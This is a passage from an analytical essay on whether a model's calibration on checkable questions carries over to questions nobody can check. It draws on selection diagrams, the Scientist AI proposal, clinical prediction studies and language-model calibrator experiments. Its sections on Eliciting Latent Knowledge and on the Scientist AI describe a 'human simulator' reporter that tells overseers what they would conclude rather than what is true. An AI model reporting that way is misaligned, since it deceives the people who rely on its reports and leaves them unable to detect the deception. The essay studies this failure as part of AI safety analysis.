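The choice depends on whether the mechanisms already differed between questions when the model made its reports, before anyone knew which questions would resolve. If the same mechanisms produced the answers, evidence and reports for all the questions, and later events determined which answers became known, R alone is enough, as with the two cities. If the mechanisms already differed, the analyst needs S-nodes. This applies to the demolished factories, whose managers lied knowing that nobody would dig.

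The analyst needs both an S-node at T and an arrow from Y to R when the source has its own filter and the target also differs from the source. Suppose that inspectors at the standing factories publish a report only when they find solvent. Then the answer affects which questions in the source get resolved, and the demolished factories still differ in their witnesses and water samples. The arrow represents the missing reports, and the S-node represents the fact that lying is safer about the demolished factories.

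Correa, Tian and Bareinboim (2019), in *Adjustment Criteria for Generalizing Experimental Findings*, use one graph with nodes for both population differences and filtering. In their example, young people on antidepressants in trials had about twice as many suicidal thoughts and behaviours as the control groups. The United States drug regulator issued a warning, prescriptions fell, and suicidal events reportedly then rose. Correa and his co-authors offer two possible explanations. The trial participants may have differed from ordinary patients in ethnicity and income, which is a population difference, and the trials excluded youths with a high initial risk of suicide, which is a filter. They propose estimating the drug's effect within each combination of background and initial risk, then weighting the results by how common each combination is among ordinary patients.

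The corresponding formula for calibration is

P*(Y=1 | q) = Σ_c P(Y=1 | q, c, R=1) P*(c | q)

The formula holds if Y is independent of both S and R given the report and the recorded content, so either an S-node at Y or an arrow from Y to R invalidates it. It also needs overlap, as does the antidepressant formula, which can't be used if the trials excluded every high-risk youth.

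## Which invariance assumptions would the world model have to satisfy?

The designers of a world model may be able to give an analyst some of the reasons needed to leave S-nodes out of a selection diagram. In the most explicit formal proposal, a 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues define the Scientist AI Predictor and argue that it would be accurate. Several of their premises imply that different variables share a mechanism, or that the Predictor treats different questions alike, though they don't draw a selection diagram. The paper presents a design and reports no experiments, so a builder would still have to meet or confirm these premises.

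### Statements, records and the posterior

The basic unit is a statement, a sentence in natural language, mathematics or code that is either true or false. Each statement has a statement-variable that equals 1 if the statement is true. The training data, D_n, are a list of n statements that someone has observed to be true. Each record is either a factual observation or a communication act. A factual observation records a direct measurement, the output of a program that someone ran, or a proven statement. A communication act records that a named source said something, with the place and date.

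For example, the Flat Earth Society stated on its website in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upward at 9.8 metres per second squared. The data can include this communication act because it did occur. The claim that the Earth accelerates upward is a separate statement, and the Predictor should give it a negligible probability because it conflicts with most of the other records.

*Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2026) explains why a model needs this separation. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. A language model trained to imitate text learns how often people write "heads", which may not be 60%. A model rewarded for correct guesses should answer "heads" every time. Neither model gives the user the actual probability. Wagner and Abend also cite evidence that language models are biased towards describing bananas as green. This is consistent with how people write, since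 they rarely bother to mention that a banana is yellow. Wagner and Abend recommend that models state probabilities explicitly, so users don't have to infer them from how likely the model is to produce each word.

Bengio and colleagues also define selection variables. The i-th selection variable identifies the i-th statement recorded in the data. These variables identify items in one dataset, so despite their name they are not S-nodes, which mark differences between two populations. They are closer to R, the variable for whether a question resolves. Bengio and colleagues treat them as exogenous, meaning their causal models contain no equations for them. But they also assume that people record only true statements, so what people record must depend on the facts. In the example of the politician's letters, a confession is more likely if the security service did open the letters. The Predictor's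 probabilities for cases without a confession will be correct only if its prior accounts for this dependence.

A candidate causal model, W, gives every statement-variable a list of causes and an equation. There are far too many variables to list, so W is a program that produces the equation for any variable on request. The prior, P_0, gives every candidate some probability and strongly favours those with shorter descriptions. Conditioning on the data produces the posterior:

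P_n(·) = P_0(· | D_n)

Developers train the Predictor so that its report for any statement Q approaches the posterior probability. An unknown process with distribution P* generates the actual facts and data. Bengio and colleagues assume that at least one candidate W is correct, meaning that it implies P*.

They call a variable observable if someone might record it directly, or if its value follows from variables that someone might record. This doesn't quite match the distinction between resolvable and unresolvable questions. Whether it rained last night on a hillside with no gauge is observable, because someone could have been there, but the question will never resolve. A minister's motive is unobservable, but a diary may provide enough evidence to score a prediction about it.

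### Which missing S-nodes would the premises justify?

One premise, informative data, requires the dataset eventually to contain as much information about the causal model as all the observable variables together:

I(D_n; W) → I(O; W)

Here O stands for the observable variables and I for mutual information, the average amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. This premise does not justify leaving out any S-node, because it concerns how much people can learn from the data they collect, not whether two populations share a mechanism. The premise would fail, for instance, if inspectors could examine tanneries but only recorded results from paint works.

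Past-future mechanism sharing is much closer to a claim about S-nodes. It requires every future variable y to have a past variable y' with an identical mechanism, f_y = f_y'. Bengio and colleagues present this as the assumption that causal laws don't change over time. They give all the random noise the same uniform distribution, so mechanisms with identical equations are identical. If the source consists of past questions and the target of future ones, this premise would justify leaving out the S-nodes at the answer Y, the direct evidence E and the testimony T, provided the analyst compares each future question with the right kind of past one. Future questions may still differ in content, but reweighting can correct for that where the populations overlap.

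The other premises mainly concern the S-node at the report Q, which allows for a model that learns to report differently on questions its developers can't score. Most records outside mathematics and the sciences are communication acts, so the Predictor would seldom receive a factual observation about politics, for example. The design therefore includes a second trained model, the Explainer, which proposes statements that might explain a query. Whenever a query involves someone's claim that x, the Explainer must propose x itself as one explanation, and the Predictor then assigns x a probability.

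This requirement means that the model includes a claim's truth as a possible cause of what people say. It doesn't establish that truth and testimony are related in the same way in both populations, so it doesn't justify omitting the S-node at T. It does weaken the case for an S-node at Q, because the Predictor gets practice with factual statements in every domain where people make claims. However, training rewards a probability for x according to how well it helps explain the records, and those records may include no check on whether x is true.

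A further assumption, factual latent dominance, is that facts will play a central part in the explanations the posterior favours. An invented example shows why they might. Suppose that half of all factories discharged solvent, and that 80% of neighbours report a discharge if there was one and 10% if there wasn't. Each neighbour then reports a discharge 45% of the time. If neighbours' reports were unrelated, two neighbours of the same factory would both report a discharge about 20% of the time, but they do so 32.5% of the time because the same event causes both reports. A causal model that includes the discharge predicts this agreement, while one that treats each report separately does not.

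If facts explain claims in every domain, the Predictor can work out its reports the same way for resolvable and unresolvable questions, which supports leaving out the S-node at Q. The assumption is weakest where facts don't affect what people say, as with the managers of demolished factories who deny everything. Agreement between neighbours can also have a common cause other than a real discharge, such as a rumour that reached both of them, and that might fit the 32.5% equally well.

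The Predictor must also interpret statements correctly. Semantic coverage means that it doesn't confidently exclude the intended reading of a statement unless the data rule that reading out. For example, "Constantine was a Christian in 312" could refer to his private belief or to his public conduct. If the posterior probability is 50% on the first reading and 90% on the second, a Predictor that weights them equally would report 70%. For a user who means private belief, that is 20 points too high, but closer than the 90% it would report if it excluded that reading.

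This would also support leaving out the S-node at Q, since the Predictor would not reinterpret a sentence merely because nobody can check it. Bengio and colleagues expect paraphrases, translations, contradictions and measurements to fix the meaning of each statement. But nobody can measure a private belief directly, so statements about private beliefs have fewer constraints on their meaning, and they are also the statements where a misreading is hardest to detect.

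The most direct support comes from the assumption that the Predictor converges to the posterior on the queries people make after training. This means that, as training continues, both the margin and the share of queries on which |Q − P_n| exceeds it go to zero. A Predictor that matched P_n on every query would apply the same rule to all of them, whether or not they resembled the checkable questions.

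But the assumption concerns a share of all queries. If 2% of queries are unresolvable, the Predictor could be within one point of the posterior on 98% of queries and still be badly wrong about every unresolvable question. This couldn't continue indefinitely if unresolvable questions remained 2% of the total, but developers have to stop training at some point. They also can't measure the remaining error directly, because computing P_n exactly is infeasible. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a Predictor with limited training may be overconfident on rare queries.

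### Is there a similar premise for unobservable variables?

Mechanism sharing matches future variables with past ones, but no premise matches unobservable variables with observable ones. The paper's definition of a past variable includes anything that might have been a cause of the data, whether or not anyone could observe it. Constantine's private belief is a past variable because it may have influenced inscriptions and coins, so mechanism sharing, which constrains only future variables, places no constraint on it. The premise does apply to a minister's motive next year, but the matching past variable could be another ruler's motive, which nobody could observe either.

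A similar premise for the calibration problem would be that every unobservable variable y has an observable counterpart y' with f_y = f_y'. It would also have to cover the evidence. The process by which a hidden fact leaves traces and leads people to talk about it would have to be the same as for some fact that people can check. The table shows which premises support leaving out each S-node in the two cases:

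| S-node left out at | From past to future | From observable to unobservable |
|---|---|---|
| Answer (Y) | Mechanism sharing | None |
| Direct evidence (E) | Mechanism sharing | None |
| Testimony (T) | Mechanism sharing | None |
| Report (Q) | Truth variables, factual explanations, semantic coverage, convergence | The same four, but with fewer measurements to fix meanings |

A single S-node at Y, E or T was enough to prevent transport in the factory diagram, so support for the last row alone does not justify transferring a calibration curve.

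The missing premise is plausible for much of physics, since the laws that govern matter nobody can reach presumably also govern matter in laboratories. It is more doubtful for motives, because if all motives are unobservable, the process that produces them has no observable counterpart. The closest substitute is a set of cases like the minister's diary, where the evidence is good enough to score a prediction.

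The premise becomes more plausible if the mechanism for testimony takes the speaker's chance of exposure as an input, like the attribute suggested earlier for moving the S-node at T. But this brings back the overlap problem. If every manager in the data faced at least a 30% chance of exposure, the data don't show how managers behave when the chance is zero, and the Predictor has to extrapolate. The assumption that past and future share mechanisms has the same limitation, because causal laws can stay the same while future events combine the laws' inputs in ways that no past event did.

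### What the Predictor's accuracy guarantees cover

Bengio and colleagues use "proposition" for results that they derive formally from their definitions and requirements, and "claim" for conclusions that also depend on informal arguments. One of their propositions is about using the Predictor as a confidence classifier for observable statements whose truth follows from the observed data. The classifier answers "true" when the Predictor's probability is close enough to 1, "false" when it is close enough to 0, and "unknown" otherwise. With enough data and computation, the classifier's error rate approaches that of a posterior based on unlimited data.

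For these statements, agreement with the posterior also ensures agreement with the world. Let A be the event that people obtain the data and a statement deduced from them is nevertheless false. The paper counts a statement as deducible only if the prior gives such an event probability zero, so P_0(A) = 0. If W* is a correct causal model, then

P_0(A) ≥ P_0(W*) P*(A)

Since P_0(W*) is greater than zero, P*(A) must be zero. The actual world therefore can't contradict a valid deduction, as long as the prior includes a correct model.

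The paper points out that the proposition doesn't apply to most statements, because most don't follow with certainty from the data. It makes an indirect argument for the rest, including unobservable statements. Nobody can deduce whether Constantine privately believed in the Christian God. But "the posterior probability that he believed is below 60%" is a mathematical statement about the prior and the data, so a sufficiently powerful computer could determine whether it is true. The Predictor can therefore learn to estimate this posterior probability, even though it can never learn whether he believed. If its error is at most three percentage points, a report of 50% means that the posterior is between 47% and 53%.

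Finally, they claim that the Predictor is accurate, by which they mean that it meets three conditions, none of which compares its report with the true answer. It approaches P_n, has semantic coverage, and is epistemically cautious, meaning that it becomes confident only when the posterior is confident too. For example, a report above 95% would violate caution if the posterior were below 90%.

| Kind of statement | Example | What the report approaches |
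|---|---|---|
| Deducible from the data | The output of a program | The true answer |
| Observable but not deducible | Rain on a hillside with no gauge | A posterior that records of similar events can correct |
| Unobservable | Constantine's private belief | A posterior that may never receive any correction |

The authors similarly concede that if contested moral statements have true answers, the Predictor is not guaranteed to converge to them.

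### Why agreement with the posterior is not calibration

A Predictor that matched P_n would be calibrated on average if the world were a random draw from the prior:

P_0(Y=1 | P_n(Y=1) = q) = q

This holds because P_n(Y = 1) is the probability that the same prior assigns to Y = 1 once the data are known. But people want to know how often statements are true in the actual world, which P* describes. For questions that keep resolving, the data move the posterior towards P*, because a causal model loses weight when it predicts badly. This correction may never happen for unobservable questions.

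For example, suppose that many officials gave contracts to firms owned by their relatives, and someone asks whether each official acted out of favouritism. There are two candidate causal models. Under W_1, 90% of the officials acted out of favouritism, while under W_2, 40% did and the others sincerely thought that the firm was the best choice. Both models predict every possible record equally well, and the prior gives W_1 a probability of 80%. The posterior odds are then the same as the prior odds:

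P_n(W_1) / P_n(W_2) = [P_0(W_1) / P_0(W_2)] × [P(D_n | W_1) / P(D_n | W_2)] = 4 × 1

If nothing else distinguishes the officials, a Predictor that matches the posterior exactly reports 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80% for each official. But if W_2 is correct, only 40% of these statements are true. More data would not change the reports, and the Predictor could have a perfect calibration curve on resolvable questions.

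This example also satisfies the premise of informative data, which ensures that people learn everything they can from the observable variables. Here those variables contain no information about which of the two models is correct, so if these are the only candidates, I(O; W) = 0 and even an empty dataset satisfies the premise.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that P_n can be wrong if the data are insufficient or the prior is bad. They judge the Predictor against P_n both in training and after deployment, so generalising to new cases becomes a matter of computing P_n more accurately. They write that whether P_n itself captures the relevant hazards is a "separate, credible question not settled by our theorems." Their approach therefore doesn't solve the transport problem, which concerns the true answers.

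The best argument for trusting the posterior on unobservable questions is probably that the prior gives higher probability to models with shorter descriptions. A causal model that has one mechanism for checkable cases and another for uncheckable ones takes longer to describe than a model with a single mechanism. If the second mechanism adds ten bits, and each extra bit halves a model's prior probability, the odds favour the simpler model by 2^10, or 1,024 to one. This is a presumption against S-nodes, similar to the one scientists make when they apply laws learned in the laboratory to places they can't visit. But if the two models fit the observable data equally well, the odds will remain 1,024 to one even if the longer model is correct.

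If the posterior did concentrate on a correct causal model, the Predictor would not need a transported calibration curve. Its reports would already account for old water tests being cruder and for some managers being able to lie safely. It would stay calibrated on any mix of questions, like the earlier model that takes everything relevant into account. For unobservable questions, this requires that, of the causal models that fit the observable data equally well, the prior favours ones that are also right about what nobody can observe.

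### Two reporters with the same record

A model could also have the right information and fail to report it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an imaginary building called the SmartVault. An AI system operates the building's machinery to protect a diamond, and the owner watches through a camera. The system's predictor forecasts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions. Some sequences would let a thief replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera while the video still looked normal. To forecast that video correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering.

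The developers therefore add a reporter, a component that uses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. They can train it only on scenes that people fully understand, for example because a weak AI is operating the building and any tampering is obvious. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce:

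- a direct translator, which converts the predictor's own representation of the scene into human terms;
- a human simulator, which works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions.

According to *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the simulator translates the observations correctly and then fills in the unobserved facts as a human would. If the people who label the training scenes make no mistakes, both reporters answer every training question correctly, so the training data don't favor either. If the labelers do make mistakes, the simulator scores better because it reproduces them.

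This is a proof of non-transportability like the one Bareinboim and Pearl gave for the drug trial in Los Angeles, with the two reporters in place of the two models of New York. Suppose that both reporters are calibrated on scenes people can check. In another 1,000 scenes, which people can't check, the video always looks normal, but 300 of the diamonds are fake. The translator gives a high probability that the diamond is real when it is real and a low probability when it is fake. The simulator gives a probability of 99% in all 1,000 scenes, but the diamond is real in only 70% of them. Calibration on the checkable scenes is compatible with either reporter's results on the uncheckable ones.

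In a selection diagram, let H be what a person would conclude. Tampering changes how H depends on the truth, so the diagram contains S → H ← Y. If the reporter is a human simulator, the diagram also has an arrow from H to Q, and conditioning on the report opens the path between S and Y. A direct translator has no such arrow, so a change at H doesn't affect its calibration. Wherever people can check the scene, H and Y agree, so nobody can tell from those scenes whether the arrow from H to Q exists. This is similar to the earlier classifier that relied on a clue, except that here the unknown mechanism is inside the model people are trying to evaluate.

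A larger set of checkable scenes would not distinguish the two reporters. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers instead rewarding reporters whose answers are more variable or more sensitive to the predictor's internal state. But a reporter could use that state as a random seed to choose among the situations a person would consider possible. Its answers would then earn the reward without being any better informed.

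The argument doesn't show that training would produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible at first sight that a reporter trained on easy questions would also answer hard ones honestly, because the predictor has already worked out what happened and the most natural way to answer may be to translate that. But they want a method that works even in the worst case, and a good record on checkable scenes can't rule that case out.

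### Could the Scientist AI become a human simulator?

The corresponding failure in the Scientist AI would be a Predictor that interprets "x" as "a careful person with the available evidence would conclude x". This interpretation would agree with every measurement and proof that people have checked correctly. It might also explain what people say at least as well as the facts do, since people's statements depend more directly on their beliefs than on the facts.

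Bengio and colleagues reply that their design makes this less likely. The Predictor can represent what people would say as communication acts, so it doesn't need factual statements for that purpose. The Explainer must also put its reasoning into words, and the Predictor assigns each statement a probability that contributes to the final answer. If an explanation sounds plausible but doesn't support its conclusion, the probabilities will be inconsistent, which training penalises. A hidden meaning would also have to fit all the related paraphrases, contradictions and measurements, and would make the model's description longer.

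These features should help against a Predictor that misinterprets statements one at a time or uses a separate ad hoc explanation for each answer. They are less effective against one that simulates careful people everywhere, because careful people's conclusions are mostly consistent with one another and usually supported by their explanations. The extra description might also be short, since a single rule could reinterpret every factual statement and the Predictor already needs a detailed model of people to explain what they say.

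The authors concede that they have not fully solved the problem, because the Predictor may have beliefs that it can't express in language and that never appear in its explanations. They argue that their safety guarantees don't depend on a full solution, because a dangerous Predictor would have to underestimate harm on many queries in a coordinated way. In their example, a mental health chatbot can cause severe harm only if the guardrail misjudges 100 conversational turns for each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, only one Predictor in 10^20,000 would make all 10,000.

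Bengio and colleagues stress that this calculation is only illustrative and that their theorem doesn't assume independence. A human simulator's errors would not be independent, because it would underestimate every danger that people fail to notice. The theorem does require that dangerous Predictors are rare among those that fit the training objective equally well, and that training doesn't make them much more common. The SmartVault example gives some reason to doubt the second condition, since training would favour a human simulator wherever the factual observations contain errors that people didn't notice.

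## What happens when calibration is moved between populations that can both be checked?

Researchers who have the answers in two populations can calibrate a model in one, apply it in the other, and score its predictions there. Such studies can't include questions that never resolve, but they show how well calibration holds in a new population and which kinds of difference between populations make it worse. Many come from medicine, where hospitals often use risk models developed elsewhere.

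### Predicting from causes and from consequences

A clinical model can predict a disease from its causes, its consequences, or both. Piccininni, Konigorski and colleagues (2020) argue in *Directed acyclic graphs and causal thinking in clinical risk prediction modeling* that calibration is likely to carry over less well when the predictor is an effect of the disease. If one population is younger than the other, and age affects the disease, the selection diagram contains the path S → age → disease → symptom. Conditioning on all the direct causes of the disease blocks this path, but conditioning on the symptom leaves it open, because the symptom is weaker evidence of the disease in a population where fewer people have it. Piccininni and colleagues add that the calibration of a model based on consequences may carry over better if the symptom and the disease share a cause.

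Fehr, Piccininni and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the transportability of clinical prediction models for cognitive impairment*, tested the idea on simulated patients. They generated the patients from a structural causal model, trained prediction models on them, and then generated four new test populations, each with one change:

- the mean age fell from 73 to 65;
- the mean age fell from 73 to 35;
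- the frequency of APOE ε4, a gene variant linked to Alzheimer's disease, fell from 46.6% to 5.0%;
- the equation that produces levels of tau, a brain protein, had different parameters.

Age and the gene variant have no causes in the model, so the first three changes alter only how common certain kinds of patient are. The fourth changes a mechanism inside the graph. For each population, Fehr and colleagues compared models that used all the predictors, only the direct causes of impairment, only its consequences, or only age, sex and the gene variant. They fitted each model with four statistical methods, ran 10,000 repetitions, and recorded the change in the integrated calibration index, the average gap between the predicted probability and the observed frequency. The models that used causes transferred better on this measure than those that used consequences.

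None of the four changes affected the mechanism for impairment, so the theory predicts this result, and the simulation mainly confirms that the theory works when its assumptions hold. Real models can still fall short of the theory. A training set of patients with a mean age of 73 contains few 35-year-olds, so even a model that uses only causes has to extrapolate to them.

The result is discouraging for questions about the past. A model that estimates whether Constantine privately believed in the Christian God relies heavily on coins, inscriptions and chronicles, which are consequences of what he believed and did.

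### How often developers use causal methods

Ploddi, Sperrin and colleagues (2024), in *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability*, looked for methods of building clinical models that would keep their performance in new populations. They included 18 papers, 13 from a search that returned 1,761 articles and five from other sources. Several described causal methods, including selection diagrams, but the review says these are "rarely used in practice" and suggests this is because few developers know about them. Another likely reason is that developers who draw a selection diagram have to defend every missing S-node, which they can avoid by training on more data instead.

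More data does not necessarily solve the problem. Ploddi and colleagues describe a study by Reps (2022), which trained models on five healthcare databases, combined the models from four, and tested the result on the fifth. The combined models were better at separating patients who had the outcome from those who didn't, but were still poorly calibrated on the new database. The record of resolved statements about politicians' letters had the same weakness.

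According to a later version of the scoping review, developers sometimes use a population other than the intended one because its data are available or convenient. People measure calibration on resolvable questions for much the same reason.

### Correction by an odds ratio

When a disease is more common in the new population, a simple repair is to multiply the odds of every prediction by the same number:

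corrected odds = predicted odds × [π* / (1 − π*)] / [π / (1 − π)]

Here π is the disease's prevalence in the source and π* its prevalence in the target. For a logistic regression, this adjustment amounts to changing the intercept, but it can be applied to the output of any model. *Transportability of Prognostic Markers* (Sadatsafavi, Pereira and Chen, 2025) cites evidence that heart disease models were less likely to do harm in a new population after being updated for prevalence.

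By Bayes' rule, the correction gives the right answer for a yes-or-no marker if the marker's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both populations. (Sensitivity is the share of people with the outcome who have the marker, and specificity is the share of people without the outcome who lack it.) That assumption is plausible for a diagnostic test if the disease causes the test result and only the disease's frequency differs, which puts the one S-node at the disease. It is harder to justify for prognosis, where the marker comes before the outcome and may be one of its causes.

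Sadatsafavi and colleagues illustrate this with a mutation of the gene BRCA1, which raises the risk of breast cancer. Let T be the mutation, V the alternative causes that can take its place, and U the further causes that every case requires. Then a person develops the disease D if

D = (T or V) and U

If U and V are equally common in both populations, a person with the mutation has the same risk in both, and the original predictions need no correction. In a selection diagram, the only S-node is then at T. The sensitivity stays constant only if the frequency of V rises and falls in proportion to the odds of T. There is no obvious reason why smoking, for example, should become more common wherever a mutation does. Sadatsafavi and colleagues found no simple rule about the causes that would keep the specificity constant.

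In their numerical example, all three causes are more common in the target, and the disease's prevalence is 46.9% in the source and 62.2% in the target:

| | Risk with the marker | Risk without it |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 75.0% | 37.5% |
| Target, actual | 80.0% | 53.3% |
| Target, after odds-ratio correction | 84.8% | 52.8% |
| Target, if the odds of every cause rise by one factor | 82.9% | 51.1% |

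The last row is their own proposal for cases where only the target's prevalence is known. Both corrections are much better than no correction, although neither is exactly right.

Both require the target's prevalence. Cancer registries publish such figures, but nobody keeps a register of how many unproven accusations against security services are true. The earlier tannery example did not need a published figure because the share of true statements could be inferred from how often the model made each report. That method also assumes constant sensitivity and specificity, and it can fail badly here. One third of people in the target have the marker, so an analyst using the source's sensitivity of 40% and specificity of 88.2% would calculate a prevalence of 76% instead of 62%. The "corrected" risks would be 92% with the marker and 69% without it. The first is further from the truth than the uncorrected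 75%, and the second is about as far off as the uncorrected 37.5%.

An analyst who knew the prevalence could have noticed the problem. If the prevalence is 62.2% and the sensitivity and specificity are the same, 29.3% of people should have the marker, but 33.3% do. Without the prevalence, the analyst has to estimate it from the marker's frequency and has nothing left to check the assumption with.

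### Moving a language model's calibrator to another benchmark

Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata ran a similar test on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight language model, in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026). They gave it questions from four benchmarks and then asked it whether each of its answers was correct. Its initial confidence was the probability it assigned to "True" divided by the total it assigned to "True" and "False".

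They then fitted calibrators, which adjust this confidence using a set of questions with known answers. A calibrator divides the answers into groups and finds the group and confidence level where adjusting the confidence would reduce the error most. It replaces the confidence there with the share of those answers that were right, and repeats this until the remaining errors are small. One version grouped answers by the question's topic. Another grouped them by the model's written reasoning, which a second language model labelled by answering ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether the reasoning expressed uncertainty or treated several answers as plausible.

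The reasoning can reveal where overconfidence on some questions cancels out underconfidence on others within a topic. On computer security questions where the topic-based calibrator gave confidences of 70% to 80%, the average confidence was 76.1% and 74.7% of the answers were right. But only 50.0% were right when the reasoning treated several answers as plausible, compared with 90.6% for the rest.

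Fedorova and colleagues also fitted calibrators on each benchmark and applied them unchanged to the other three, which gives twelve transfers. The table shows some of the resulting Brier scores, where lower is better. MMLU and MMLU-Pro contain multiple-choice exam questions, while TriviaQA and PopQA contain questions with short factual answers.

| Fitted on | Tested on | No calibrator | Topic groups | Reasoning groups |
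|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | MMLU | 0.233 | 0.127 | 0.113 |
| MMLU-Pro | MMLU | 0.233 | 0.142 | 0.118 |
| TriviaQA | MMLU | 0.233 | 0.185 | 0.128 |
| PopQA | MMLU | 0.233 | 0.432 | 0.240 |
| PopQA | PopQA | 0.382 | 0.114 | 0.125 |
| MMLU | PopQA | 0.382 | 0.468 | 0.245 |

The topic-based calibrator from PopQA works very well on PopQA, but on MMLU it nearly doubles the Brier score, to 0.432. Reporting 50% confidence for every answer would have given a better score, 0.25. The Brier score also depends on how well the confidences separate right answers from wrong ones, but calibration measured directly gets worse too. Within MMLU's topics, the root-mean-square gap between confidence and accuracy rises from about 33 percentage points to about 56.

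Fedorova and colleagues suggest that topic groups transfer poorly because one benchmark's topics may not represent another's questions. That can't be the main reason for the failure on MMLU, because a calibrator fitted on PopQA without any groups scored 0.439 there. A simpler explanation is that Qwen3-8B answered 21% of the PopQA questions correctly and 83% of the MMLU questions. A calibrator fitted on PopQA is adjusted to a benchmark where most answers are wrong, so it is poorly suited to MMLU, where most are right. In a selection diagram where Y is whether the answer is correct, the analyst would need an S-node at Y unless some recorded variable accounted for this difference in accuracy.

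The reasoning labels account for part of it. Calibrators based on them had a lower Brier score than those based on topic in all twelve transfers. They did worse than the uncalibrated confidence in one transfer, while the topic-based calibrators did so in three. An answer that follows an admitted guess is less reliable on any benchmark, and the answers to PopQA questions may include more guesses. An analyst could label the reasoning on unresolvable questions in the same way, since this doesn't require knowing the correct answers.

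However, scores remain poor where the two benchmarks differ most in accuracy, even after a large improvement. The reasoning-based calibrators scored 0.240 when moved from PopQA to MMLU and 0.245 in the other direction, hardly better than always reporting 50%. Answers with the same reasoning labels and the same initial confidence must therefore differ in accuracy between the two benchmarks. The experiment also covers only one small model, and a stronger one might have more similar accuracy on the four benchmarks.

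### Transfer of verbal confidence

Another set of transfers had better results. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studies the confidence readers infer from phrases such as "I believe" and "probably". Three language models stood in for human readers and estimated how confident each answer sounded. Yeh and colleagues fitted a two-parameter correction on 30% of one benchmark's questions, and another language model then rewrote answers with phrases that matched the corrected confidence.

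Researchers fitted a calibration correction on one benchmark and applied it to another, using five models and three benchmarks: MMLU, SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). On average, the transferred correction improved calibration for every pair of benchmarks, but often by less than a correction fitted on the target benchmark. A correction fitted on MMLU reduced calibration error by 21% on SQuAD 2.0 and 12% on TruthfulQA, compared with 43% and 40% for corrections fitted on those two benchmarks.

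A correction learned on another dataset sometimes worked better than one learned on the target dataset. The correction from TruthfulQA reduced the error on SQuAD 2.0 by 47%, compared with 43% for SQuAD 2.0's own correction. Yeh and colleagues explain that this can happen when the target's bias is too weak for a calibrator to learn much from it and the source has a stronger bias in the same direction.

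An analyst can't check the direction of miscalibration on unresolvable questions. Models tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, so a correction that lowers confidence would improve calibration on hard questions and worsen it on easy ones. If unresolvable questions are mostly hard, a correction from hard resolvable questions probably has the right sign, but it may be the wrong size.

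### Calibration in several populations at once

Fitting a calibrator on one benchmark doesn't show which relationships hold everywhere and which hold only on that benchmark. Calibration in many populations at once can separate the two, under the conditions of the theorem by Wald and colleagues mentioned earlier.

The reason is easiest to see in their lung cancer setting, with invented numbers. Suppose that half of the patients in every hospital are ill, and that a classifier adds up its features to get a score s, which it converts into a probability so that s = 2 becomes 88%. If the scores of ill and healthy patients follow bell curves with the same variance v, and their means are the same distance from zero on opposite sides, the true log-odds of illness are

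log-odds = s × m / v

where m is the difference between the two means. The classifier is calibrated in a hospital if m/v = 1.

Let the score be the sum of two independent features. One is a stable symptom with m = 1 and v = 1 in every hospital. The other is a mark that technicians put on X-rays, which they use differently in each hospital:

| Hospital | m for the mark | v for the mark | m/v for the score | Patients rated 88% who are ill |
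|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2/2 = 1 | 88% |
| B | 3 | 3 | 4/4 = 1 | 88% |
| C | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5/2 = 0.75 | 82% |
| D | −1 | 1 | 0/2 = 0 | 50% |

The classifier relies on the mark and is calibrated in A and B only by coincidence. The problem shows up in hospital C before anyone uses the classifier in D. A classifier that ignored the mark would have m/v = 1 in all four hospitals.

The theorem generalises this. If there are more than twice as many hospitals as unstable features, a linear classifier that is calibrated in all of them must give every unstable feature a weight of zero, so it is also calibrated in every other hospital that fits the model. The hospitals must be in "general position", which rules out special patterns, such as the mark having m = v in every hospital. Such patterns have probability zero if the hospitals' parameters vary continuously and independently.

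A second theorem covers linear regression on the outcome's causes and its unstable effects. The number of populations must exceed the number of unstable effects, and must also exceed the number of causes plus two. Under mild further conditions, a regression that is calibrated in all of them must give the effects zero weight and the causes their correct coefficients.

Both theorems assume normally distributed features and unlimited data. Wald and colleagues also assume no hidden variables and no direct effect of the environment on the outcome. They describe the theorems more as a motivation for their method than as a full justification.

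Their experiments went beyond these assumptions. They trained 300 models on images of digits with misleading colours and compared each model's average calibration error in the training populations with its accuracy in a new one. The correlation was −0.92, so models that were better calibrated in the training populations were usually more accurate in the new one. They also retrained the top layers of image classifiers with a penalty for miscalibration in each population. For classifiers that detect tumours in tissue, this raised the average accuracy in an unseen hospital from 66.7% to 75.8%. Accuracy across the four original training runs had a standard deviation of 14.4 points, so the size of the gain is uncertain. These tests also measured accuracy in the new population, which can improve without the probabilities becoming calibrated.

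The main obstacle for unresolvable questions is that the theorem can exclude only features whose relation to the outcome varies among the training populations, which would all consist of resolvable questions. Suppose that managers tell the truth whenever someone might check and lie whenever nobody can. Their statements would be equally reliable in a hundred resolvable populations, and a model that believed them could be calibrated in all hundred. Adding questions from more subjects or countries would not help unless some of them involved statements from people who expected never to be caught lying.

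### How many answers from the target would be enough?

Later work has found limits to using stable features for transfer. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary training on source data frequently beats the causal methods on realistic benchmarks. The source populations often don't reveal which features are stable, and a model restricted to the stable ones may predict poorly. The paper also points out that source data alone, however much there is, cannot establish that a set of features is stable between the source and the target. Establishing this also requires some knowledge of the causal graph and of what differs between the populations.

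Kostin and colleagues ask how much partial knowledge is worth when researchers also have a few answers from the target. In their example, doctors predict skin cancer in a population with a different skin tone. They know skin tone changes one symptom but aren't sure about a second, so one candidate model uses only the causes of the disease and another also uses the second symptom. The second model is better if that symptom is stable; otherwise, the first is safer.

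The number of target answers needed to choose between such candidates is roughly

n ≈ log(M) / Δ

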